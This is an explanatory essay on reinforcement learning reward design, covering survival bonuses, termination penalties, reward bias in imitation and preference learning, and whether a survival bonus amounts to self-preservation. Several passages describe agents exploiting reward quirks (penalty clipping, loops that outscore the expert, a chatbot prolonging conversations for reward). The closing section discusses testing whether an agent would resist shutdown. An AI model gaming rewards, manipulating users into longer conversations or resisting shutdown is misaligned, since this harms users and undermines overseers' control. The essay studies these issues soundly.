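A termination penalty of P has the same effect on the best policy as a bonus of P(1 − γ) per step, but changing γ affects a fixed penalty and a fixed bonus differently. In the earlier example of a robot with three gaits, walking earns 1 point per step with a 0.002 chance of a fall, while standing earns nothing and is safe. With a penalty and no bonus, walking earns 1 − 0.002P per step on average, so it beats standing whenever P is below 500, whatever the discount factor. With a bonus of 1 per step and no penalty, walking is best at γ = 0.99 but standing is best at γ = 0.999.

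The drawback is that the agent rarely receives the penalty. Many programs learn from batches of 256 stored steps. If the agent falls once in 1,000 steps, about three-quarters of the batches contain no fall, and a batch that does contain one may require a change of 100 points in a single estimate. With a bonus, nearly every step in every batch carries a small reward.

The starting value estimates also matter. If they are near zero, an agent trained with a penalty treats every untried movement as safe until it leads to a fall, while an agent trained with a bonus at first treats every pose as no better than having fallen and raises its estimate with each step it survives.

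A penalty for failure has to be larger than the loss the agent could avoid by failing early. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross a maze without stepping into lava. The agent lost 0.1 points on every step it was not at the goal, and the episode ended after 32 steps or when it stepped into lava. An agent that wandered for all 32 steps without finding the goal scored −3.2. Without a penalty, an agent that reached lava on its 8th step would have scored −0.8. Their penalty of 10 lowered that score to −10.8, which made wandering the better option.

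In navigation tests, larger penalties made agents more cautious. The agents ran into hazards less often but also earned less reward for the task.

### Choosing a value for the end state

Programs normally set the end state's value V to zero, but Yin and colleagues let the designer choose it. By the earlier algebra, an agent that gets the same reward b on every step prefers longer episodes when V is below b/(1 − γ) and shorter ones when V is above it.

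In tests on CartPole at γ = 0.99, where the threshold is 100, the algorithm A2C learned to keep the pole up for the full 500 steps with V = 0 but dropped it within ten steps with V = 100.1. DQN lasted more than 100 steps with V = 100.1 but still did worse than with V = 0.

With V = 100.1, an episode of T steps is worth 100 + 0.1γ^T, so dropping the pole on the 10th step instead of the 500th gains only about 0.09 points. That incentive alone probably doesn't explain A2C's collapse. A likelier cause is a problem Müller and Kudenko warned of, in which a large final reward misleads an agent whose estimates start near zero.

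The reverse happened on Acrobot, in which a two-link arm loses 1 point per step until it swings its tip up to a target height. Both algorithms finished in under 100 steps with V = 0, but ran to the 500-step limit with V = −100.1, just below the threshold.

A safe value is harder to find when rewards vary. Yin and colleagues built a ten-state task that gives 0.1 to 0.2 points for an ordinary step and 20 for entering the end state. At γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth between 10 and 20 points, so an agent with V = 0 gets more by leaving. Their formula guarantees that the agent will stay if V is below about −2,178, or a still lower value when chance affects whether the agent reaches the end. But a V of about −10 is enough to reduce the return from leaving to 10, the minimum return from staying. The formula therefore gives a safe value, but one far lower than necessary, and very large penalties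 cause their own problems in training.

For harder tasks, Yin and colleagues spread the correction over the episode. Their program computes a bonus for each episode, which can be negative, and adds it to every reward in that episode. The bonuses are set so that episodes with a higher undiscounted total also have a higher discounted one. At γ = 0.97, this significantly improved results on Hopper, Walker2D and a lunar-landing task over five runs. They argue that spreading the correction makes training steadier, but they didn't compare it with a single correction at the end on these tasks.

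### Rewards that never fall below zero

If rewards are never negative, an agent can't do worse by continuing an episode than by failing, since it receives zero reward after a failure. Hämäläinen and colleagues' exponential rewards are never negative, so they removed the agent's incentive to let the pendulum fall early.

An exponential reward turns a cost c into e^(−c). A cost of 0 gives a reward of 1, a cost of 1 gives 0.37, and a cost of 5 gives 0.007. A lower cost always gives a higher reward, but the differences shrink as behaviour gets worse. Reducing the cost from 6 to 5 raises the reward by only 0.004, so a badly performing agent gets little guidance. It also has little reason to survive, because a fall loses only the small future reward it expects. Designers can multiply the cost by a small constant before taking the exponential, which keeps the differences larger at high costs, but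 they then have to tune the constant.

The total reward has to stay at or above zero, so having some positive terms is not enough. In *MIMIC-MJX*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated animals to copy recorded movements, rewarding similarity and penalising energy use. If the energy penalty in such a reward exceeds the similarity reward, the agent again has a motive to fail. Their virtual rat trained on five-second clips. In longer tests, where an episode ended if the rat's pose strayed too far from the recording, about 83 per cent of episodes were still running after two minutes.

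A cruder method is to replace every negative total reward for a step with zero. The untrained Ant loses about 0.3 points on an average step. Ignoring forward movement, this change would raise that average to about +0.05, so longer episodes would score better than short ones. But nearly four-fifths of its steps would score 0. The reward on those steps would be the same whether the Ant was thrashing wildly or had almost stopped, so it would lack the information it needs to improve.

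Clipping can also change the best policy. Suppose a steady gait earns 1 point on every step, while a lurching gait alternates between −4 and +3. Lurching loses half a point per step on average, so the steady gait is better. Clipping raises the −4 to 0, so lurching now averages 1.5 points per step and beats the steady gait. An agent can exploit this by concentrating its penalties in a few very bad steps. It can exploit exponential rewards in a similar way, because making a bad step worse lowers the reward only slightly.

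### Ending the episode at the first violation

A constraint, unlike a penalty, prevents the agent from making up for a fall with extra speed. In a constrained decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit C. If each fall has a cost of 1 and C is 0, the agent may not accept any risk of falling, however much speed it would gain.

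Sun and colleagues turn a constrained problem, in which the total cost must not exceed C, into an ordinary one that they call an early-terminated decision process. The program adds up the costs during the episode and, once the total exceeds C, ends the episode with one last reward. They prove that if this last reward is low enough, the best policy for the new problem also solves the constrained one.

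The proof covers tasks without randomness, where a policy either always respects the limit or always breaks it. A low enough final reward then makes every policy that breaks the limit worse than the best one that respects it. In tasks with randomness, even a careful policy may sometimes fail. No single penalty is large enough to guarantee the same result there, and increasing the penalty keeps making the agent more timid, as in the navigation tests.

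Early termination also spares the agent from exploring states it should never enter. For deterministic tasks with finitely many states, Sun and colleagues compare how much reward a learner can lose before it finds the best policy, with and without early termination. If 600 of 1,000 states are violations that the agent can't leave, the worst-case loss is about 2.5 times as large without early termination.

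They tested this on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid by training with and without termination. They left the survival bonus out of training, because without termination it would add the same total to every episode, and restored it for the final scores. Both TD3 and their own variant of it learned to move forward when a fall ended the episode, but neither did when the episode continued.

Termination was therefore enough without the usual bonus, although a small penalty probably remained. Sun and colleagues list a final reward of −1 for every task except the mazes. At γ = 0.99, this penalty is equivalent to a bonus of 0.01 per step, a hundredth of Walker's usual bonus.

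This result is hard to reconcile with Reda and colleagues' result, in which a walker also trained with TD3 fell forward when it had no bonus. The two groups used different simulators, and the −1 may have helped a little, but neither explanation has direct support. Whether an agent needs a bonus seems to depend on task details that these experiments didn't isolate.

With early termination, an agent that keeps failing near the start sees little of the task. Sun and colleagues address this by adding a small memory network that summarises the agent's last few steps. In the harder maze setting, their agent succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for plain TD3 and at most 1 of 10 for either of two standard methods for constrained problems.

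They also ended episodes at the first violation on tasks that allow some. In a car-driving task with a limit of 50 violations, this led to fewer violations and more reward than tracking how many were left. But they point out that this method fails if the only route to the goal crosses a forbidden strip, because an agent that is allowed to cross once never learns what to do on the other side if its training episodes always end at the strip.

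### Shrinking the future instead of ending it

Termination treats a slight violation and a serious one alike. Milosevic and colleagues replace it with a continuation probability α, which is 1 for an acceptable step and lower for a violation. It multiplies both the reward for the step and the discount factor:

reward = αr, discount factor = αγ

With α = 0, this is ordinary termination with no reward on the failing step. With values in between, the agent loses part of its future reward.

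In their experiments, α = e^(−λc), where c measures how far the agent exceeds its limits and λ sets how strongly that lowers α. With λ = 0.2 and c = 0.5, α is about 0.905. If the agent otherwise earns 1 point per step forever at γ = 0.99, one such violation lowers its return from 100 to 90.5. Repeating the violation at every step lowers it to 8.7.

The method needs non-negative rewards because a violation would otherwise make a negative future less bad. If the future is worth −50 points, a violation with α = 0.9 raises that to −45. For tasks with negative rewards, Milosevic and colleagues therefore add a positive constant, a survival bonus, to the reward at every step during training.

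They also show that such a bonus is exactly the weight on a constraint that requires a minimum probability of survival up to a random stopping time. The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to add the constraint to the objective with a weight, then adjust the weight until the agent meets the constraint. Here, the weight is a constant added to every reward. A designer could therefore choose a survival probability and let the program find the bonus, although the paper leaves a full test of this to future work.

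Earlier robotics papers used termination to enforce limits on individual steps. Milosevic and colleagues cite *Constraints as Terminations* (2024), on legged robots, and *SoloParkour* (2024), on robots that move using vision. Their main contribution is to work out the constrained problem that such methods solve.

The researchers tested the approach on simulated humanoids with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, setting limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of each footfall. They compared it with a method that adjusts the penalty for effort during training. They scored realism by the share of the gait cycle in which the movement stayed close to human recordings, and the two methods' best scores were within two percentage points of each other on every body. On the 90-muscle humanoid, the approach trained more steadily and reached its best score after 21 million steps, compared with 90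 million for the other method. The researchers did only three runs per body and set the limits separately for each body.

On Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that limits the average total cost, violations fell substantially overall. But on the CarButton task, one of the two new algorithms either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward, depending on λ.

In general, a survival probability can't replace an average cost. With λ = 0.2, a policy that always accumulates 5 units of cost has a survival probability of 37 per cent. A policy that accumulates none in 37 per cent of cases and 1,000 units in the rest has the same survival probability, but its average cost is about 630. Once survival is almost impossible, further violations hardly change the survival probability. Milosevic and colleagues also stress that a low α discourages an action without forbidding it, so the method doesn't guarantee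 safety.

### Survival as the whole objective

Milosevic and colleagues also trained the policy for the 22-muscle humanoid on survival alone. It survived no better than before and did worse at the task. This was a side test on one body, but it suggests that removing competing rewards doesn't necessarily make an agent better at staying alive.

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, had more success on a simpler problem. He defined the objective as the probability of surviving a given number of steps, and derived the reward for each step as

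r = log(probability of surviving the step)

If the reward for each step is the natural logarithm of the probability of surviving it, a safe step earns 0 and a step with an even chance of death earns −0.69. The probability of surviving several steps is the product of the probabilities for each step, so the sum of the rewards is the logarithm of that product.

The agent maximises an average of logarithms, so its objective doesn't exactly match the original one. For example, a policy that always survives with probability 0.5 has an average reward of −0.69. A policy that survives with probability 1 in half of its episodes and 0.2 in the others survives more often, 60 per cent of the time, but its average reward is lower, at −0.80. The logarithm makes the agent avoid very dangerous situations even when this lowers its overall chance of survival.

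Yoshida's test used a grid of nine squares with one food object and one poisonous one. The agent's battery lost 1 point per step and gained 5 from food. The agent was certain to survive with its battery at 60, and less likely to survive the further the battery moved from that level. Poison halved its chance of survival. The agent learned to hold its battery near 60, and the median amount of poison it ate was zero. An agent that acted at random typically survived for no more than 25 steps.

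These rewards are never positive, so an agent could in principle get a higher total by ending an episode early. Yoshida's derivation adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps, but his training episodes stopped at death. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving the next step, its reward for that step is −6.9. Eating poison first gives a reward of −0.69 and an even chance of dying before the −6.9 step, so the agent's expected total is higher if it eats the poison. This problem probably didn't show up in the grid because an agent with a battery near 60 loses almost no reward by staying alive.

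The method also requires the designer to know the chance of surviving each step. With this probability, the agent can learn that a low battery is dangerous before it has ever died from one, which it cannot learn from a constant bonus.

*Survival Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper by Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, uses "survival" in a different sense, taken from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to occur. Here the event is reaching a goal, so "surviving" means not having reached it yet, and the agent tries to get there quickly. In the basic version, the agent loses 1 point per step and the episode ends at the goal.

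This reward makes the agent hurry, and nothing that happens after arrival affects its return. The agent therefore learns "bang-bang" control, pushing its controls to their limits. A simulated humanoid learned to reach its target in every test episode, but it lunged at full speed and fell on arrival. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a target hit it so hard that the cube slid past.

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues changed the event from reaching the goal to staying there for k steps in a row. The agent still tries to finish quickly, but a lunge at the goal no longer counts. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the target, compared with almost none before. With k = 20, the arm also learned to leave the cube in place.

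The length of stay needed depends on the body, because a cube stays where the arm leaves it but a humanoid has to keep balancing. In a test with smaller networks, the researchers estimated the chance that an agent would be outside the goal after completing its stay. For the arm, this chance fell to about 30 per cent at k = 4. For the humanoid, it was still close to 100 per cent at k = 8 and about 43 per cent at k = 32.

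The method spent more time at the goal than a leading alternative in 7 of 12 tasks. Its clearest gains came when a four-legged robot had to cross a maze. It did worse on the hardest pushing task because the arm rarely touched the cube during exploration, so the method had little to learn from.

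## Unintended survival incentives in learned rewards

In the cases so far, the designer wrote the reward and could decide whether to include a constant. A reward learned from demonstrations or from people's judgements usually contains a constant that nobody chose. If episodes can end early, this constant gives the agent a reason to prolong them (survival bias) or cut them short (termination bias).

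### A classifier's output as the reward

Adversarial imitation trains an agent to behave like an expert, using recordings of the expert instead of a handwritten reward function. For each step, which consists of a state and the action taken in it, a classifier estimates the probability D that the step came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent receives more reward the closer D is to 1, so it learns to take steps that the classifier classifies as the expert's. The classifier keeps training on the agent's latest behaviour. The best-known version is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL).

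Researchers use several formulas to turn D into a reward. The table compares three of them, using natural logarithms.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (probably the agent's step) | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 (undecided) | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 (probably the expert's step) | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rise with D, so each gives a higher reward to steps that more closely resemble the expert's. But the first is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus, and the second is never positive, so it favours ending the episode early.

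Perfect imitation doesn't remove this constant. If the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the classifier's best output is D = 0.5, and the first formula gives a reward of 0.69 at every step. At γ = 0.99, that is equivalent to a penalty of 69 for ending the episode. Under the second formula, ending the episode instead avoids a loss of 69.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) observe in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the first formula has worked well in tasks that need a survival bonus, and that researchers often use the second in tasks where each step should carry a penalty. To choose between them, a user needs some knowledge of the task's true reward, but imitation learning was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

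### A loop that outscores the expert

One example has a start state, a middle state and a goal that ends the episode. The only move from the start is to the middle. From there, the agent can go on to the goal or back to the start. The expert reaches the goal in two moves, while the agent takes four because it goes back to the start once.

The best possible classifier sets D to the expert's share of a move divided by the sum of the expert's and the agent's shares:

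| Move | Share of the expert's moves | Share of the agent's moves | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |
| Middle to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0.99, the two paths have these returns:

expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The loop earns a second reward for the first move and loses only about 2 per cent of the goal reward through the delay. In general, if the first move pays r₁ and the goal move pays r₂, the expert's path is better only if

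r₁ < r₂ (1 − γ²)/γ

At γ = 0.99, the first reward would have to be below about 0.022, or 0.02 times the goal reward, but it is 0.69. Kostrikov and colleagues give the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 using base-10 logarithms, which shrink both in the same proportion and don't affect the comparison.

With these rewards, the expert's path earns the highest return only if γ is below about 0.73. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, find a similar limit for expert paths of any length. They assume a perfect classifier that gives a fixed reward for the expert's action and zero for any other. An agent can then copy the expert up to the last move and alternate between wrong and right actions forever. This earns a higher return than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.618.

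The classifier discourages looping to some extent. The more often the agent loops, the smaller the share of its moves that reach the goal, and the higher the goal reward becomes. But after n loops that reward is only log(n + 2), while looping forever from the middle state is worth about 34.5. The agent would have to loop roughly a thousand trillion times in an episode for the goal reward to equal that value.

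### What the sign achieves without an expert

In one test, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with one that always outputs 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step and learned nothing from the expert. On Hopper it still scored about 1,000 points per episode, a third of the expert's score. It also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state.

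Hopper's own scoring also includes a survival bonus worth up to 1,000 points, so the hopper may have done little more than stay upright. A decent score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned anything about the expert.

In two further tests, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People demonstrated the tasks with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. With the reward −log(1 − D) and a value of zero after the episode ended, the arm completely failed to imitate the people, even with 600 demonstrations.

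Jena and colleagues ran a similar test with a constant negative reward, log 0.5, on small grid tasks. When the agent only had to walk to a goal square, it succeeded in every test episode without any demonstrations. When it first had to pick up a key and unlock a door, it succeeded in 25 per cent of episodes. A constant negative reward gives the agent an incentive to end the episode, but doesn't guide it through the steps of a longer task.

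### Learning a reward for the end state

Adversarial imitation programs usually give the absorbing state a reward of zero, often implicitly. Kostrikov and colleagues instead use the classifier to score the absorbing state, as they do every other state. They add a number to each state's description that is 1 for the absorbing state and 0 for all others, and they set the absorbing state's other numbers to zero. Each recording that ends in termination also gets an extra step from the absorbing state back to itself.

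If the classifier's output there gives a reward of d per step, the return from the last ordinary step, which pays r, becomes

r + γd/(1 − γ)

Suppose an expert always ends at a goal and the agent imitates it perfectly. The classifier then outputs 0.5 for the absorbing state too, so the first formula also gives that state a reward of 0.69 per step. The implied penalty for ending, (b − d)/(1 − γ), is zero because b and d are equal.

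Recordings of an expert hopper that never falls contain no absorbing steps. The classifier learns that only the agent reaches the absorbing state, so D is close to 0 there and falling leads to a low reward. The same rule can therefore encourage an arm to finish its task and a hopper to stay up.

Adding γd/(1 − γ) to the last reward was much less stable in practice, so the agent learns the absorbing state's value by bootstrapping. With the full method, the arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations. The published algorithm also uses the third formula, log D − log(1 − D), so the absorbing state may not be the only reason the arm learned quickly.

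Jena and colleagues object that the method uses the same absorbing state however an episode ends, so reaching a goal and stepping into lava lead to the same learned reward. An agent may then treat any ending as good because the expert's episodes also end. They add that users may not be able to add an extra state to a task, particularly outside a simulator.

They compared the reward formulas on five grid tasks, using 1,000 recordings from a trained expert. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

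| Task | What ends the episode | −log(1 − D) | log D | Learned end-state reward | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind a locked door | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors, though only the red one counts | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, which counts only if the red one is already open | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
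| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

With the always-positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit on every task. With the learned end-state reward, the agent scored 26 per cent on GoToDoor, about what it would get by opening a door at random, which fits the objection well. On the other two tasks with several endings, it usually picked the right ending.

These figures come from three seeds with 20 test episodes each, so the gap between 93 and 97 per cent on GoToDoor amounts to only two or three episodes. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the end-state method and trained it with PPO instead of TD3, so the original may perform differently.

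### The limits of a neutral reward

Jena and colleagues recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which they call neutral because it can be positive or negative. If the classifier is again perfect, the expert's action earns R and any other action earns −R. Each wrong move in a loop now cancels the reward from a right one, and failing early replaces the expert's last reward of R with −R, so neither stalling nor failing can earn more than the expert's path. An agent that imitates perfectly gets D = 0.5 and a reward of 0 per step, the same as in the absorbing state.

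Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned that an untrained agent, by contrast, gets mostly negative rewards early on because the classifier easily recognises it. At D = 0.1 the agent loses 2.2 points per step, so it does better to end the episode. They report that this formula leads to worse policies and unstable training in tasks with a survival bonus if the absorbing state gives zero reward.

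*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) tested the formulas on six simulated control tasks. The scores below are for GAIL with PPO and five expert recordings, and a score of about 1 means successful imitation.

| Task | Can a fall end the episode? | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
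| Reacher, an arm that reaches for a target | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three formulas work on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where every episode has the same length. In tasks where a fall ends the episode, only the always-positive formula works reliably. All three formulas use the same information from the expert, which suggests that the sign of the reward makes the difference.

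Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought. But none of the six tasks rewards the agent mainly for ending the episode quickly, so a positive reward had little chance to cause stalling. The learning algorithm matters too. On BipedalWalker, the neutral reward did very well with TD3 but poorly with PPO.

The same tests also show that the constant can be too large. Using D as the reward worked about as well as −log(1 − D) on every task. Using e^D, which is close to D plus a bonus of 1 per step, lowered the score to 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and about zero on Ant. Wang suspects that e^D gives too much reward for steps that look nothing like the expert's. Reda and colleagues' walker had a similar problem with a bonus of 5.

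### Opposite biases under one name

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) provides a set of small diagnostic tasks for programs that learn from human data. Two of them test for this bias. The agent moves back and forth between two states and can leave for an end state whenever it is in the second. An episode lasts at most 10 steps.

EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− are identical tasks except that every reward is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. The agent should therefore stay as long as possible in EarlyTerm+ and leave at the first chance in EarlyTerm−. A program that does well on one and badly on the other has a bias toward or against ending episodes that it didn't learn from the expert.

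Freire and colleagues tested three published implementations of GAIL over 15 seeds, using recordings from an optimal expert. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. A comparison of two imitation programs on Hopper could therefore reflect the sign of their rewards rather than how well they learn from the expert.

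### What equal-length comparisons leave open

A program can also learn a reward from people's choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. These comparisons covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, but they were enough to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots.

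The usual method fits a reward function to the choices and then trains the agent on it. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the learned rewards in the two clips, the model assumes that

probability of choosing the first clip = 1/(1 + e^(S₂ − S₁))

Knox and colleagues studied this with a delivery task in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move earns a reward of −1 on white road and −2 on brick. The total reward is −3 for a clip of three white moves and −4 for a clip of two white moves and one brick move. The model predicts people will choose the first clip with probability 0.73.

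Adding 3 to every reward changes the sums to 6 and 5 but leaves the prediction at 0.73. The rewards fit the choices equally well whatever constant is added, however many comparisons people make, because clips of the same length all gain the same amount. But with 3 added, every move earns 1 or 2 points, so an undiscounted agent does better to drive around forever than to deliver anything. The choices only show which moves are better than others, so they can't determine whether moving is better than having finished.

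*DERAIL*'s two tests are an extreme case. Every step has the same true reward, so all clips of equal length tie and comparing them gives no information. The preference-learning program that Freire and colleagues tested kept its random initial reward function. In some runs this happened to produce expert behaviour, while in others the agent did no better than chance.

In practice, the learned rewards still end up with some constant offset. Knox and colleagues list several ways researchers have set it, including normalising the rewards and penalising large network weights. The papers don't discuss the assumptions about the task behind these choices. For example, if normalisation centres the rewards on zero, an average step earns the same as a step after the episode ends, whether the agent is supposed to survive or to finish.

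### Comparisons that include an ending

Knox and colleagues' own remedy is to include clips in which the episode ends partway through, and to fix the reward for the remaining steps at zero. Suppose one clip reaches the destination on its first move and another shows three moves on white road. Leaving aside the reward for arriving, the sums are −1 and −3, so the model predicts that people will choose the first with probability 0.88. With 3 added to every ordinary reward, the sums are 2 and 6 and the predicted probability falls to 0.02, so people's choices can rule out the wrong constant.

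They tried this with 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had passed a test of their understanding of the delivery task. The first batch contained no clips that ended early, and agents trained on it with the usual model always did worse than an agent that moved at random. The researchers then collected comparisons that included early endings. When they removed these from the full set, performance again dropped severely.

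The remedy assumes that people judging the clips place no value on the time after an episode ends. If finishing a delivery frees the vehicle for another job, they may value an early finish, and fixing the value of the remaining time at zero would misrepresent their view.

Knox and colleagues also propose a different model of how people choose, based on regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. A clip of two steps toward a goal and a clip of two steps away from it may both score −2, but people are likely to prefer the first, which has no regret. Adding a constant to the rewards can change which decisions are best, and therefore each clip's regret, so comparisons can reveal the constant even when the clips have equal lengths. The drawback is that the program has to re-estimate the best behaviour each time it adjusts the reward function.

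Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, study what happens when people choose based on regret but the program assumes they choose based on total reward. The program then learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one in that state. If these scores are exact, the best action always gets 0 and every other action gets less, so no loop can earn a positive total and the best policy stays the same.

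Small errors can bring the problem back. An undiscounted agent circles forever if any loop has a total slightly above zero, and always ends the episode if every loop's total is below zero. Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on small grids by comparing an agent that used the learned scores as rewards with one that took the action with the highest score. The agents' performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better.

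Adding clips with early endings brought the best action's score closer to zero but not all the way. Knox and colleagues therefore warn that the usual method still often gives agents an arbitrary bias toward or away from ending the episode.

### Giving every episode the same length

Another remedy is to make every episode run for the same number of steps, so that the constant adds the same amount to each episode's return and cancels when returns are compared. Knox and colleagues note that this is common practice and that Christiano and colleagues did it too.

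Fixed episode lengths also make tests of learned rewards fairer. A rule that ends the episode when the agent falls contains information about the task, because it singles out falling. Combined with a positive reward, this information let the hopper reach a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. With fixed lengths, the agent has to learn that falling is bad from the expert or from people's choices.

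The method works only if the learned reward still applies after the fall or the goal. Padding a short episode with zero-reward steps gives the agent the same incentives as ending it. The simulator has to keep running, and the reward function has to score a hopper on the floor or a vehicle parked at its destination. People need to compare clips of these situations, or the reward function may score them inaccurately. The training data will also include long stretches of the hopper on the floor.

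Language models trained on human preferences avoid the problem in a different way. According to Knox and colleagues, developers typically treat each reply as a complete task with a single reward, even when the model is meant for long conversations. Every episode then has one step, so the constant can't affect which reply is best. Knox and colleagues find this choice hard to justify, because a reply can affect the rest of a conversation. But if a developer added up the same learned rewards over a whole conversation, the constant would matter again. At an average of 0.5 points per reply, 20 replies would earn 10 points and 5 replies only 2.5, so the model would gain by keeping the user talking.

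## Whether a survival bonus amounts to self-preservation

A chatbot that scores higher by prolonging conversations and a humanoid that stands still to avoid losing its survival bonus both appear to want to survive. "Wanting to survive" can mean four different things here, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The reward function pays for each step survived | The reward function and the termination rule |
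| The best policy avoids termination | A calculation that includes all the rewards, the discount factor and the risks |
| The trained policy avoids the failures it met in training | Tests of the trained agent on those same hazards |
| The agent pursues survival as a goal | Tests with unfamiliar threats, where surviving takes actions that training never rewarded |

A reward function can include a survival bonus without making survival the best policy. If a robot's effort penalties exceed its bonus, it earns a higher total reward by falling immediately. Training also doesn't always find the best policy, which is probably why Reda and colleagues' walker fell forward when it had no bonus.

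The step from avoiding familiar failures to pursuing survival is the largest. A CartPole agent receives only the position and speed of the cart and the pole, so it cannot detect a person reaching for the computer's power switch. It can still become very good at balancing, and that skill is no evidence that it would try to stop the person.

A fair test of self-preservation needs a threat that the agent can observe and recognise as a threat. For example, researchers could tell a robot that understands language that its run will end in the room behind a certain door, then see whether it avoids that door. A policy that only turns joint angles into torques can't be tested this way. None of the walker experiments included such a test, so they show at most that a walker learned not to fall.

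### Death as a state with zero reward

Researchers have worked out how reward determines whether AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, seeks or avoids death. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Some of these hypotheses assign probabilities that add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, after which it observes and does nothing.

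Suppose an action leads to an observation worth 1 point with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0.5 points with probability 0.2. The missing 0.1 is the chance of death. The expected reward for the step is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8. If we add an explicit death state, entered with probability 0.1 and worth zero forever, the expected reward is still 0.8. Martin and colleagues prove that the two descriptions give every policy the same value. The agent therefore treats death as an absorbing state with reward zero, even though no one specified that reward.

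Two further proofs concern a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. An action that leads to certain death has a value of zero, and Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has some other value. If no reward is negative, that other value must be positive, so the agent never chooses certain death. If all rewards are negative, every action that might keep the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent chooses certain death whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore makes death the best outcome instead of the worst.

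The proofs cover only certain and immediate death, so an agent with positive rewards may still take risks. At γ = 0.99, a safe life that earns 0.1 points per step is worth 10 points, while a life that earns 1 point per step but has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step is worth about 50. Martin and colleagues also caution that no computer can run these agents exactly, and that the agents people build may behave differently.

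An AIXI agent that has to learn about its environment becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives. If one hypothesis gives a 10 per cent chance of death on every step and another predicts the same observations but no death, each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. If the two start out equally likely, the safe one is about 200 times as likely after 50 steps. Only death would be evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Its estimate of the risk on the path it follows eventually falls to zero, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

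An episodic agent doesn't have this problem, because it can fail thousands of times in training and learn from every failure.

Even for AIXI, the death interpretation is optional. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the missing probability can just as naturally represent total ignorance of what comes next. The usual value function is also a special case of their approach, so the formula alone doesn't show that the agent is reasoning about death. Episodic tasks don't have this ambiguity because the program marks termination explicitly.

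### Survival as a means to another reward

An agent can have a reason to stay upright even if it gets no reward for doing so. Suppose a walker receives 100 points for reaching a goal and no other reward. If it falls on the way, it never reaches the goal. The table compares the reward this walker loses by falling with the loss for a walker that receives only a bonus of 1 per step, at γ = 0.99.

| Time of the fall | Loss for the walker with a goal and no bonus | Loss for the walker with a bonus and no goal |
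|---|---|---|
| 100 steps before the goal | 36.6 | 100 |
| 10 steps before the goal | 90.4 | 100 |
| After reaching the goal | 0 | 100 |

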